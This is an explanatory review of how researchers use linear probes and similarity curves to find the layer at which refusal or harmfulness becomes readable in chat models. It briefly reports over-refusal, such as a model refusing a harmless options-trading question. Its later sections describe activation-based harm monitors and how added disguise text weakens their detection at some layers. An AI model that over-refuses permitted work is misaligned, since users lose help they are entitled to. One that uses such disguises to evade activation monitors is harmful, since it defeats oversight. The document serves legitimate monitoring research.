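# The layer depth at which refusal becomes readable inside a language model

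## What it means to read a refusal at a given layer

A chat model is a language model that developers first train on text in general and then train to answer some requests and decline others. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, define refusal as declining to comply with a request that violates a usage policy, typically in words such as "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that." Before the first word of a reply appears, the model passes the prompt through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Researchers ask how many layers the prompt must pass through before they can use the activations to predict whether the reply will be a refusal.

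Researchers mostly use three methods to read a refusal at a given layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. A second method measures how similar the activations for different requests are at each layer, which led one group to call a range of layers "safety layers". The logit lens translates intermediate activations into the words they favour.

### Two requests on their way through a model

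*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) includes two requests answered by different models. When asked for a defamatory article claiming that a U.S. president is addicted to heroin, Meta's chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct began its reply with "I cannot create content". Google's Gemma 7B IT was asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health and began with "Sure, here are the benefits". Suppose that a single model receives both requests and begins its reply to each with the same words as in the paper.

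The software first wraps each request in a chat template. A chat model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and the template adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. Without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*. Templates differ in length. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 2's template as having only a closing instruction marker after the request, and Llama 3's as having an end-of-turn marker, a header naming the assistant and a line break.

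The model then converts each token into a vector, its embedding. In the model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe, which has eight billion parameters and 32 layers, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Every layer updates the vector at every token position in two steps. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified and without the normalization that precedes each step, layer l computes at position i:

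m = x(l−1) + Attention(x(l−1) at position i and all earlier positions)

x(l) = m + FeedForward(m)

Attention moves information between positions, so it can bring information about "defamatory" into the vector of a later token. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. Both steps add their output to the vector already at each position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

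After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The most likely token is "I" for the heroin request and "Sure" for the yoga request. The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one. The readings discussed here come from the pass over the prompt, before the model has produced any tokens.

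### Which position to read

Each layer has one vector per token, so a researcher has to choose a position as well as a layer. Most studies use the final prompt position, the last token before the reply begins, which usually belongs to the chat template. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the vector for a token in the middle of the request contains no information about later words. Kulumba and colleagues point out that only the last position has access to the entire input. The model also computes the next token from this position, so the information that determines whether a reply starts with "I" (as in "I can't") or "Sure" must be in that vector by the end of the last layer.

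The template ends every prompt with the same token, so the heroin request and the yoga request start from the same embedding at the final prompt position, and no classifier can tell them apart from that embedding alone. (If a model mixes position information into its embeddings, they would also reflect the length of the prompt.) A probe at this position can only pick up information about the request that attention has carried over from earlier tokens.

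Some researchers also read the instruction-end position, the last token of the user's own request. According to Zhao and colleagues, the vectors at both positions contain information from the whole instruction and differ only in whether they also include information from the closing template tokens. At the instruction-end position, though, the embeddings can differ between requests, sometimes for trivial reasons. Arditi and colleagues print the yoga request with a full stop at the end and the heroin request without one, so a classifier could tell these two apart by punctuation before any layer has run.

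### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the method for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without altering it. For a label with two values, such as refused and answered, the probe is one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

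Here h is the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid converts w·h + b into a probability p. A total of 2 gives p = 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a prompt's activation lies.

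To train the probe, a researcher runs a set of labelled prompts through the model, stores h for each, and adjusts w and b until the values of p fit the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The fitting problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so training can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. To profile the whole model, the researcher trains a separate probe at every layer, so a 32-layer model needs 32 probes.

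Researchers keep the probe simple because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the concern that a classifier's success may then reveal more about the classifier than about the model. Even a linear probe can memorize when there is little data. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred prompts, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the training prompts is almost no evidence that refusal is readable at that layer.

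The relevant score is the probe's score on held-out prompts, which were not used to train it. Near-copies of training prompts do not test whether the probe works on new ones, so Collu and colleagues group similar prompts into clusters before splitting the data.

Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out prompts that the probe classifies correctly, usually with a threshold of p = 0.5. It needs a baseline for comparison, because if the model refuses 80 of 100 prompts, always predicting refusal is 80% accurate. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold or on the proportion of refused prompts. It is the probability that the probe scores a random refused prompt higher than a random answered one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

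Accuracy and AUC can diverge when a probe ranks prompts fairly well but its dividing line is badly placed. Suppose a probe gives three refused prompts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered prompts scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With the dividing line at 0.5, it classifies three of the five prompts correctly, for an accuracy of 60%. But it ranks five of the six possible pairs of a refused and an answered prompt correctly, for an AUC of 0.83.

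"Refusal is decodable at layer 10" therefore means that a particular kind of probe, on held-out prompts, predicts a particular label better than a particular baseline. The onset layer, the first at which a readout passes some threshold, depends on the same choices and on the threshold. If accuracy climbs gradually across layers, a 95% threshold will give a later onset than an 80% threshold for the same model. And if a researcher picks the best of 32 layers by looking at the test scores, the best score will tend to overstate the probe's accuracy. Collu and colleagues treat their own maximum as descriptive for this reason.

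### Layer numbers and relative depth

Models differ in how many layers they have, so comparisons between them often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Layer 10 of 28, for example, has a relative depth of 36%. Two models don't necessarily do the same work at the same relative depth.

A reported depth also depends on how layers are numbered. Kulumba and colleagues number 32 layers from 0 to 31, so the output of their layer 10 comes after eleven layers of processing. Ferrando and colleagues call the embedding layer 0, so their layer 10 activation comes after ten. Arditi and colleagues count from 1 but record the activation at the start of a layer, so theirs comes after nine. In a 28-layer model, "layer 10" would mean a depth of 39%, 36% or 32%, respectively. Small gaps between published depths may be due only to these numbering differences.

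### What can be predicted, what the layer computed, what the model uses

A good probe score at layer 10 means that a researcher can predict the label from the activation there. It does not show that layer 10 computed the information. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that information persists in this stream unless a later layer deletes it, so what layer 4 wrote may still be readable at layer 10 or 25. Earlier layers may also have computed the information at another token position, with attention moving it to the final position some layers later.

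If the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the reply, so in that sense the refusal is already in the embeddings before any layer has run. Alain and Bengio make the general point that processing adds no new information about the input, but later layers can rearrange that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion far more easily in the photograph. A layer-by-layer probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use the information at each layer. An onset layer therefore shows, at most, that the model had put the label, or something correlated with it, into linear form at that position by that layer.

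A high probe score does not show that the model uses the information when it writes its reply. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and Belinkov considers this separation a main limitation of the method because the probe shows only a correlation. Ferrando and colleagues give the same warning. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activation and see whether the reply changes.

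### Four kinds of case

So far, "the label" has meant whether the model refused or answered. Many studies label their prompts differently, and that difference matters more than any detail of the probe. A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse or answer it, which gives four combinations.

| Request and reply | Example | Source label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | The defamatory article | Harmful | Refused |
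| Harmful, answered | A harmful request that gets past the model's safety training | Harmful | Answered |
| Harmless, answered | The benefits of yoga | Harmless | Answered |
| Harmless, refused | "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" | Harmless | Refused |

The question about options comes from Zhao and colleagues, who report that Llama 3 refused to answer it. A strangle is an ordinary trading strategy, so the refusal was a mistake of the kind researchers call over-refusal.

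A source label depends on the kind of prompt, and in practice on the dataset the prompt came from. For example, Arditi and colleagues take harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. These labels can be assigned without running the model. Class names can be misleading, though. Collu and colleagues call one class "refusal", but they fill it by source, with requests from harmful or refusable datasets.

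An outcome label depends on what the model under study did, so the same prompt can have different labels for different models. Researchers have to collect and sort the replies, and the common shortcut is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful. Replies that open with a disclaimer and then comply are hard to sort. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades, from full refusal to full compliance, and then merges them into two.

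Harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses take effort to find. Zhao and colleagues found that models accepted almost no requests from two standard harmful datasets under the normal template, so they added a third, Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request. For over-refusals, they tested each model on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words like "kill", and kept the prompts it refused.

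Suppose a researcher skips that effort and collects only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. The source labels (harmful or harmless) then match the outcome labels (refused or answered) on every prompt, so a probe for harm and a probe for refusal, trained the same way, will have identical weights and identical scores at every layer. Those scores can't be used to tell whether the probe is picking up a coming refusal or topic recognition, which is a representation of what the prompt is about, including that it is harmful, with no response yet settled.

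An overall figure can hide the fact that a probe detects harm rather than refusal, even when the data include a few mixed cases. Suppose a model is given 100 prompts and refuses 45 harmful ones, answers 45 harmless ones, answers 5 harmful ones and refuses 5 harmless ones. A probe that gives every harmful prompt the same high score and every harmless prompt the same low score would predict refusal with 90% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90, despite being wrong on all ten mixed prompts.

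## Probe accuracy layer by layer

The result of a layer-by-layer probing study is a curve of held-out accuracy against layer. Collu and colleagues publish the accuracy at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers), Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (36 layers) and Qwen-3.6-27B (64 layers), so readers can work out how much the onset layer depends on the threshold. The researchers call layers "blocks", count them from 1 and record the activation after each one, so layer 10 means the activation after ten layers of processing.

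### From prompts to a curve

Collu and colleagues took 3,620 harmful requests from five public collections, including 1,960 from the largest, Harmful QA. Harmless requests came from Alpaca. They removed duplicates and requests that other researchers had classed as harmful but that seemed unlikely to make a model refuse.

Requests from different collections differ in style as well as content, so a probe could score well by picking up the style. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave a language model one harmful and one harmless request and asked it to swap their styles. In their example, the harmful request is a question about making an untraceable poison, and the harmless one is an instruction to identify a song that fits a situation. After the swap, the harmful request is an instruction to identify a way of making the poison, and the harmless one is a question about describing the situation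 with a song. The researchers repeated this until they had 4,982 "refusable" and 5,000 compliant prompts. Since the five collections supplied only 3,620 harmful requests, a language model must have written at least 1,362 of the refusable prompts.

The prompts were then split into a training set (70%), a validation set (15%) and a test set (15%). A separate embedding model turned each prompt into a vector, an algorithm grouped prompts whose vectors were within a cosine distance of 0.3, and each group went entirely into one set. The test set contains about 1,500 prompts. Because the two classes are almost equal in size, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

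The researchers then ran every prompt through each model and stored the activation at the final prompt position after every layer. They trained one linear probe per layer, 128 in all, with the same settings each time.

### What the labels record

Collu and colleagues label their prompts mainly by source, though a model's behaviour played some part in the filtering. According to the paper, an aligned language model answered the harmful requests, and a second model judged the replies. But the instructions printed for that judge are for scoring user prompts, ten at a time, on whether they violate usage policies, and don't mention replies.

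The paper describes a single labelled dataset for all three models, and nothing in the procedure suggests that the researchers relabelled prompts to match each model's response. A harmful request that Llama answers would count as "refusal" in Llama's curve. The researchers acknowledge that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses, and suggest that this variation may contribute to the high accuracy in early layers. The curves are best read as showing how early a linear probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. By contrast, *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of over-refusal in response to emotional requests, trains its probes to separate refusal from compliance.

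Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B raises a further problem because it is a safety classifier rather than an ordinary chat model. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers further trained Qwen3 chat models on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. Given a user's request, the resulting model outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, and a category of harm. It may still be able to refuse a request if used as a chat model, but in its intended use there is no refusal for a probe to predict. Its curve shows how a model trained to classify harm separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so only the other two curves come from models whose normal use includes refusing requests.

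### How the threshold changes the onset layer

In Llama, the linear probe classifies 88.9% of test prompts correctly at layer 1. Accuracy rises to 95.4% at layer 4 and 99.3% at layer 10, and then stays nearly flat. The two Qwen models start at almost the same level, 89.0% and 88.2%, but need more layers to reach 99%. (How much of the accuracy at layer 1 comes from wording alone is a separate question.)

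The table below gives the first layer at which each probe reaches each of three thresholds, with relative depth in brackets. It also includes results for the small neural networks that Collu and colleagues trained on the same activations.

| Model | Probe | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Linear | 3 (11%) | 4 (14%) | 10 (36%) |
| | Small network | 1 (4%) | 4 (14%) | 11 (39%) |
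| Qwen3Guard-4B (36 layers) | Linear | 2 (6%) | 8 (22%) | 17 (47%) |
| | Small network | 2 (6%) | 7 (19%) | 16 (44%) |
| Qwen-3.6-27B (64 layers) | Linear | 2 (3%) | 6 (9%) | 21 (33%) |
| | Small network | 2 (3%) | 4 (6%) | 13 (20%) |

For the largest model, the same accuracy curve puts the linear probe's onset at 3% of the network's depth with a 90% threshold and at 33% with a 99% threshold. The order of the models also changes with the threshold. Llama has the latest onset in relative depth at 90%, and Qwen3Guard has the latest at 99%.

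The choice of accuracy threshold is arbitrary. On 1,500 prompts, a 90% threshold allows 150 mistakes and a 99% threshold allows 15. Reaching 90% shows that the activations contain a good deal of information about the label, while the 99% threshold comes closer to identifying the layer at which a linear probe can classify almost every test prompt.

Even with a fixed threshold, the onset layer can depend on a single prompt. With a threshold of 99%, the onset for the linear probe on Qwen-3.6-27B is layer 21, or 33% of the network's depth. The probe scores 99.00% there and 98.94% at layer 16, a difference of about one prompt on a test set of this size. One more correct answer at layer 16 would have moved the onset to 25%. After layer 21, accuracy falls below 99% for six layers, then stays at or above it from layer 28 to layer 62, so a rule requiring accuracy to stay above the threshold for at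 least five layers would move the onset to 44%.

### Why the best layer means little

Once a curve flattens out, most of the differences between neighbouring layers are small enough to be chance. If a probe's true accuracy is p and the test set contains n independent prompts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0026

The standard error is about 0.26 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 99.0% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 98.5% to 99.5%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because prompts in the same cluster are similar and so not fully independent.

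Llama's best linear probe is at layer 10, with 99.34% accuracy, or about 10 mistakes. The layer 11 probe scores 99.14%, or about 13 mistakes. Because all the probes use the same test prompts, comparisons between layers are more precise than the standard error suggests. But suppose the layer 11 probe misclassified the same 10 prompts as the layer 10 probe and 3 others. If the two probes were equally good, all three disagreements would still favour the same layer a quarter of the time, so the gap could be due to chance.

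Collu and colleagues name layers 10, 17 and 32 as the best for the linear probe in the three models, but they compared only layers in the first half of each network. Over the full depth, the probe scores highest at layer 29 in Qwen3Guard and at layer 42 in Qwen-3.6-27B, where it classifies about one more prompt correctly than at layer 32. Collu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is too similar across the network to be a good guide to which layer is most useful.

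Some larger differences on the plateau may be real. Llama's accuracy falls from 99.3% at layer 10 to 98.3% at layer 28, which is about 15 extra mistakes. Each of its last five layers scores lower than every layer from 10 to 13. For this set of prompts, the label seems to become slightly harder for a linear probe to read in the layers nearest the output.

### Linear probes and small networks

A linear probe can only use information that lies along a single direction in the activations. Collu and colleagues also trained a small neural network at each layer of the model, with two hidden layers of 16 units each, to check whether the linear probe was missing something.

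The network probe does better than the linear probe in the early layers. At layer 2 of Llama, it scores 92.8%, compared with 89.9% for the linear probe. The gap is widest at layer 4 of Qwen3Guard, where the scores are 94.4% and 90.2%. From layer 16 onwards, the two probes are within 0.8 points of each other in all three models.

One explanation is that early layers hold some of the information in a form that a single direction can't capture, and that later layers rearrange it. Another is that the linear probes in early layers needed more than the fixed 100 passes through the training data. The published accuracies fit both explanations. From about the middle of the network, the linear probe is nearly as accurate as the other classifier, so the choice between them barely affects the height of the plateau.

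In Qwen-3.6-27B, the small network first reaches 99% accuracy early, at layer 13, but this result is fragile. Its accuracy drops from 99.2% at that layer to 97.9% at layer 14 and does not return to 99% until layer 16.

### How harm readings change with depth

An accuracy curve summarizes a whole test set at each layer. Other studies track how the reading for a single prompt changes from layer to layer, or test whether several layers together predict better than one. The studies below all train classifiers on labels for harmful or unsafe content, so they measure how well a classifier detects harm, not how well it predicts refusal.

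Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, find a "harm direction" at each layer. They use linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for the direction along which two groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They then calculate how closely a prompt's activation h points along the harm direction v:

p = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the cosine for harmful prompts is near zero up to about layer 8 (25% of the depth), then rises steadily and ends at around 0.4 or higher. For harmless prompts, it stays near zero on average.

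Projections can stay near zero in the first few layers even though probes already score above 90% there. If harmful prompts had values close to 0.02 at some layer and harmless ones had values close to 0.00, both would look like zero on a graph that runs up to 0.4. A classifier could still separate them perfectly if the values varied little within each group. A rising projection means that the harm direction accounts for a growing share of the activation, but harm may be readable before the rise begins.

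Mohammad and Bayazıt also define an onset layer for each prompt, as the first layer where its projection passes a fixed threshold. The average depends heavily on the kind of harm. In the 32-layer Llama model it is:

- 7.4 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- 9.1 for violence and physical harm
- 11.3 for cyberattacks
- 14.2 for direct harmful requests
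- 19.4 for social stereotypes.

A test set made up mostly of jailbreaks would therefore give an earlier onset than one made up of direct requests, even with the same model and threshold. The earlier onset for jailbreaks is surprising because the researchers argue that jailbreaks reveal their intent only gradually. Jailbreaks often have an unusual form, such as a long role-play scenario, and the harm direction may be responding to that form in the early layers.

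Mohammad and Bayazıt train a small classifier on seven features of each prompt's trajectory, including the final value, the onset layer and how consistently the projection rises. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. With Llama, the final value alone gives an F1 of 84.7 out of 100, and all seven features give 86.3. When the researchers replace the harm directions with random ones, the classifier still scores 77.2. With the proper harm directions but only the first ten layers, it scores 80.4, only about three points more than with random directions.

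### Position and movement across layers

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) examined more directly whether the useful information lies in where a prompt sits at each layer or in how it moves between layers. They tested nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks. At each layer they calculated three margins, each measuring how far a prompt is from the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, and on which side. One margin is the score w·h + b from a linear probe, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability.

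They sorted features of these margins into three groups and trained a classifier on each:

- Features of position, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side, gave an average AUC of 0.954.
- Features of movement towards the unsafe side gave 0.900.
- Features of the curve's shape, including the first layer at which a prompt crosses the boundary, gave 0.851.

The classifier reached 0.955 with all the features together. Adding the features for how a prompt moved and when it first crossed over gave almost no improvement over the position features alone. However, the position features include the net change from the first layer to the last, so they contain some information about the overall rise that Mohammad and Bayazıt describe.

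The two studies differ on how much a prompt's onset layer helps classification. When Mohammad and Bayazıt remove the onset feature from their classifier, its F1 score falls by 0.9 points on each of three models. They call onset the most valuable addition to the final projection. Sim and Park find that adding the whole group of shape features leaves the AUC unchanged. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the scores, datasets and definitions of onset all differ. In both studies the effect is small, and most of the classifier's performance comes from the prompt's position in the later layers.

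### Combining several layers

The measured gains from reading several layers instead of only the best one range from almost nothing to several points. If each layer held the same information about harm, a classifier would gain nothing from reading more than one.

Sim and Park found that the best single-layer probe had an average AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.954 for a classifier that combined linear scores from every layer. The difference looks larger when each classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts. At that rate, the single-layer probe caught 68.6% of unsafe prompts and the combined classifier caught 74.7%.

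*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that combining information across layers improves F1 by 8 points over single-layer probes. It also reports that middle layers do better than the last one, similar to the slight decline at the end of Llama's curve in Collu and colleagues' data. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), however, the AUC for detecting unsafe requests stays between 0.9560 and 0.9579 whether the detector reads one layer or eight. The same design improves with extra layers when it detects hallucinations, where the AUC rises from 0.775 to 0.799. This makes it less likely that the detector cannot use the extra layers, and suggests that a single layer already holds most of the information needed to recognize an unsafe request.

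In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues give a reason to combine layers even when one layer scores very well on ordinary prompts. They trained a small network at each layer to separate 1,000 harmful prompts, from a set based on explicit images, from 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. In Qwen3-4B (36 layers, with the embedding counted as layer 0), the probe detects very little at the embedding and improves sharply at layer 1. The weak result at the embedding is expected if every prompt ends in the same template token.

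Liu and colleagues then disguised the harmful prompts by adding text. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text placed before the request left detection high in early layers but reduced it sharply in deeper ones. Text placed after the request mostly reduced detection in the middle layers. No layer was reliable against every disguise, so they combined layers that tended to fail on different prompts, such as layers 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

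### Prompts from unfamiliar sources

Collu and colleagues' probes plateau near 99% on test prompts that come from the same collections and the same rewriting process as the training prompts, although splitting by cluster keeps near-copies out of the test set. Sim and Park used a harder test, training on six benchmarks and testing on the seventh. The average AUC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842, and the AUC on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user conversations, was 0.751.

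A simpler method, which uses the direction between the average safe activation and the average unsafe one, generalized better than fitting the boundary that best separates the training prompts. Combined across layers, these directions had a lower AUC than the best single-layer probe on familiar benchmarks (0.911 against 0.941) but a higher one on unfamiliar benchmarks (0.889 against 0.842). On ToxicChat they reached 0.877. Sim and Park also measured how far apart the two classes were in the late layers. With the fitted linear boundaries, the separation on the unfamiliar benchmark averaged 43% of its value on the training benchmarks, while the separation along the class-average directions did not shrink.

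A probe may therefore exceed 99% accuracy partly by using features specific to the prompt collections it was trained on. An onset layer based on that threshold applies to prompts from similar sources, and the same probes might never reach 99% on requests collected another way.

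## Similarity curves and the "safety layers"

Researchers can also measure how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless requests are at each layer, without training a probe. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for four chat models in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They concluded that a short run of consecutive layers, which they named "safety layers", matters most for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and that the first layers do not recognize malicious content. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Collu and colleagues, whose probes separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones after a single layer.

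### Comparing pairs of requests

Li and colleagues put every request into the same template, which ends with a colon, so the vector at the final prompt position starts out identical for all requests.

The researchers recorded this vector after every layer for 100 normal and 100 malicious requests. They then drew 500 random pairs of two normal requests, 500 of two malicious requests, and 500 of one normal and one malicious request. They calculated each pair's cosine similarity at every layer and averaged the results into one curve for each kind of pair.

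Cosine similarity changes unevenly with the angle between two vectors. Widening the angle from 0 to 10 degrees lowers the cosine by only 0.015, while widening it from 80 to 90 degrees lowers it by 0.17. Li and colleagues therefore also worked with the angles themselves and calculated an angular gap at each layer:

angular gap = average of [angle(normal, malicious) − angle(normal, another normal)]

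If two normal requests are 40 degrees apart on average, and a normal and a malicious request are 48 degrees apart, the gap is 8 degrees. The subtraction is meant to remove the difference that any two unrelated requests would show.

In all four models the gap is close to zero in the first few layers, starts to widen at a later layer and then levels off. Malicious requests differ little from each other at any layer. The researchers connect this with the uniform way chat models refuse. Phi-3-mini, for example, begins with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." When they repeated the comparison with each model's own chat template, the gap appeared and levelled off at about the same layers.

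These curves use source labels, but for these models the labels almost match the outcomes. On a standard set of 520 malicious requests, the four models answered between 0.8% and 5.8%. A widening gap could therefore reflect the topic of the request, the coming refusal or both.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same numbers of prompts and pairs, but compares activations at the start of a model's reasoning and again at its final answer.

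### What a flat curve can hide

Li and colleagues take the flat early part of the curve as a sign that the first layers process malicious and normal requests in the same way. But an average distance or angle combines all the dimensions of the activation, so a difference along one direction can have too little effect on the average to be noticeable.

Suppose each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and in every dimension the values for different prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes have the same average except along one direction, where the averages are 5 apart. The typical distance between two prompts is then:

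same class: √(2 × 4,096) = 90.51

different classes: √(2 × 4,096 + 5²) = 90.65

The class difference adds only 0.14 to the distance, or about 0.15%. Distances between individual pairs vary by about 1, roughly seven times as much, so the two curves would overlap on a graph.

On the same activations, a linear probe that uses only the one useful direction would classify 99.4% of prompts correctly. Its dividing line is halfway between the two averages, 2.5 standard deviations from each.

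The difference is similarly hard to see in angles. Suppose all the activations also share a large component, perpendicular to the class difference, so that two normal prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.75. The angle is then 41.41 degrees between two normal prompts and 41.46 degrees between a normal and a malicious prompt. The class difference would have to grow from 5 to 50 before the gap reached about four degrees, and by then the probe would already be almost perfect.

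The size of the shared component varies between models, so raw similarities are hard to compare. *COSMIC* (2025), which looks for refusal directions, finds that the similarity between harmful and harmless activations varies greatly across layers and is abnormally high in Gemma-2-27B-IT. The paper suggests that this could make a good refusal direction very hard to extract from that model. But high similarity alone does not show that extraction is hard, because a large shared component raises the similarity of all pairs without making the classes harder to separate.

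The example assumes that the probe has found the right direction. A researcher has to estimate that direction from data, and with 4,096 dimensions this takes many prompts. If the researcher uses the difference between the two class averages, 100 training prompts per class would give an accuracy of about 89% on new prompts, and 3,500 per class, roughly the size of Collu and colleagues' training set, would give about 99.2%. A probe trained on Li and colleagues' 200 prompts might therefore also have missed some of the available information, though far less than the similarity curve did.

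A second problem is that the gap also depends on how varied each class is. For squared distances, with each class's variance added up over all dimensions:

(normal–malicious)² − (normal–normal)² = (class difference)² + malicious variance − normal variance

If the malicious prompts in the example had a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 1, the typical distance between a normal and a malicious prompt would be 90.20, shorter than the distance between two normal prompts, even though the class averages would still be 5 apart. Since Li and colleagues found that malicious requests stay close together, their measure may understate the difference between the classes, and the gap may appear at a later layer than the difference does.

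*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for models that take images as well as text. A layer counts as a candidate only if safe–unsafe pairs are consistently further apart than both safe–safe and unsafe–unsafe pairs. This prevents researchers from mistaking greater variety within one class for a difference between the classes. But it would miss the difference in the example, because the normal prompts there are further from each other than from the malicious ones.

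In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of Li and colleagues' four models, and on two others. Using 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts, they report high accuracy at various layers. Together with Collu and colleagues' results, this makes it unlikely that information about the two classes is missing wherever the similarity curve is flat. These results don't establish that the early layers recognize malice, since a probe may be picking up differences in wording.

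### Why base models show no gap

Li and colleagues also ran the comparison on the base versions of three of their models. (The base version of Phi-3-mini is not public.) They found no noticeable gap at any layer and concluded that base models cannot distinguish malicious from normal requests and that safety layers result directly from safety training.

Yet probes that Zhou and colleagues trained on base models separate the two kinds of request. Both findings can be true of the same activations. In the example above, a class difference of 5 is too small to see in the angles, but a probe can still use it to reach 99.4% accuracy. If training increased the difference to 50, the similarity curve would show a clear gap, while the probe's accuracy would barely change. On this reading, the base model already represents the difference, and later training makes it a much larger part of the activation.

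The researchers considered whether the gap might come from differences in how the two kinds of vector are distributed. They rejected this explanation because they would expect such differences to appear from the earliest layers, and in base models too. Both expectations assume that a difference in distribution would be large enough to affect the average angle, but the example shows that it need not be. There is also no reason to expect an immediate gap at the final prompt position, where every vector starts out the same.

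The comparison with base models is still good evidence that the large separation comes from later training. But it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat versions were also trained to follow instructions.

### Scaling the weights of a range of layers

Li and colleagues considered the similarity curves too imprecise to show exactly where the safety layers begin and end, so they added a second stage that scales layer weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by a factor α slightly above 1 increases its contribution to the residual stream, and a factor below 1 reduces it.

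In Llama-3-8B, scaling layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious requests that the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so the researchers could not tell from this count whether layer 6 belonged in the range. They instead counted how many of 721 harmless requests containing potentially dangerous verbs, such as "How to kill time?", the model refused. Chat models refuse many of these by mistake, so this count could rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues' probes classified over-refused prompts much like malicious ones, which helps to explain why such requests are sensitive.

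The search begins with the range in which the gap appears and widens. The researchers first move the end of the range, keep the end that produces the most refusals, and then do the same for the start. For Llama-2-7B, with α = 1.15, they obtained these counts:

| Step | Layers scaled, counted from 0, with number of refusals out of 721 |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 169 |
| Moving the end | 9–12 (187), 9–13 (227), **9–14 (237)**, 9–15 (218), 9–16 (219) |
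| Moving the start | 8–14 (263), 7–14 (268), **6–14 (297)**, 5–14 (189), 4–14 (202) |

The final ranges for the four models are below. The relative depths take into account that the researchers count from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 6–14 | 22–47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 6–12 | 22–41% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 38–50% |
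| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6–11 | 39–67% |

Li and colleagues describe the safety layers as lying in the middle of the network. In three of the models, though, the whole range is in the first half. Only Gemma-2B's range extends past the midpoint.

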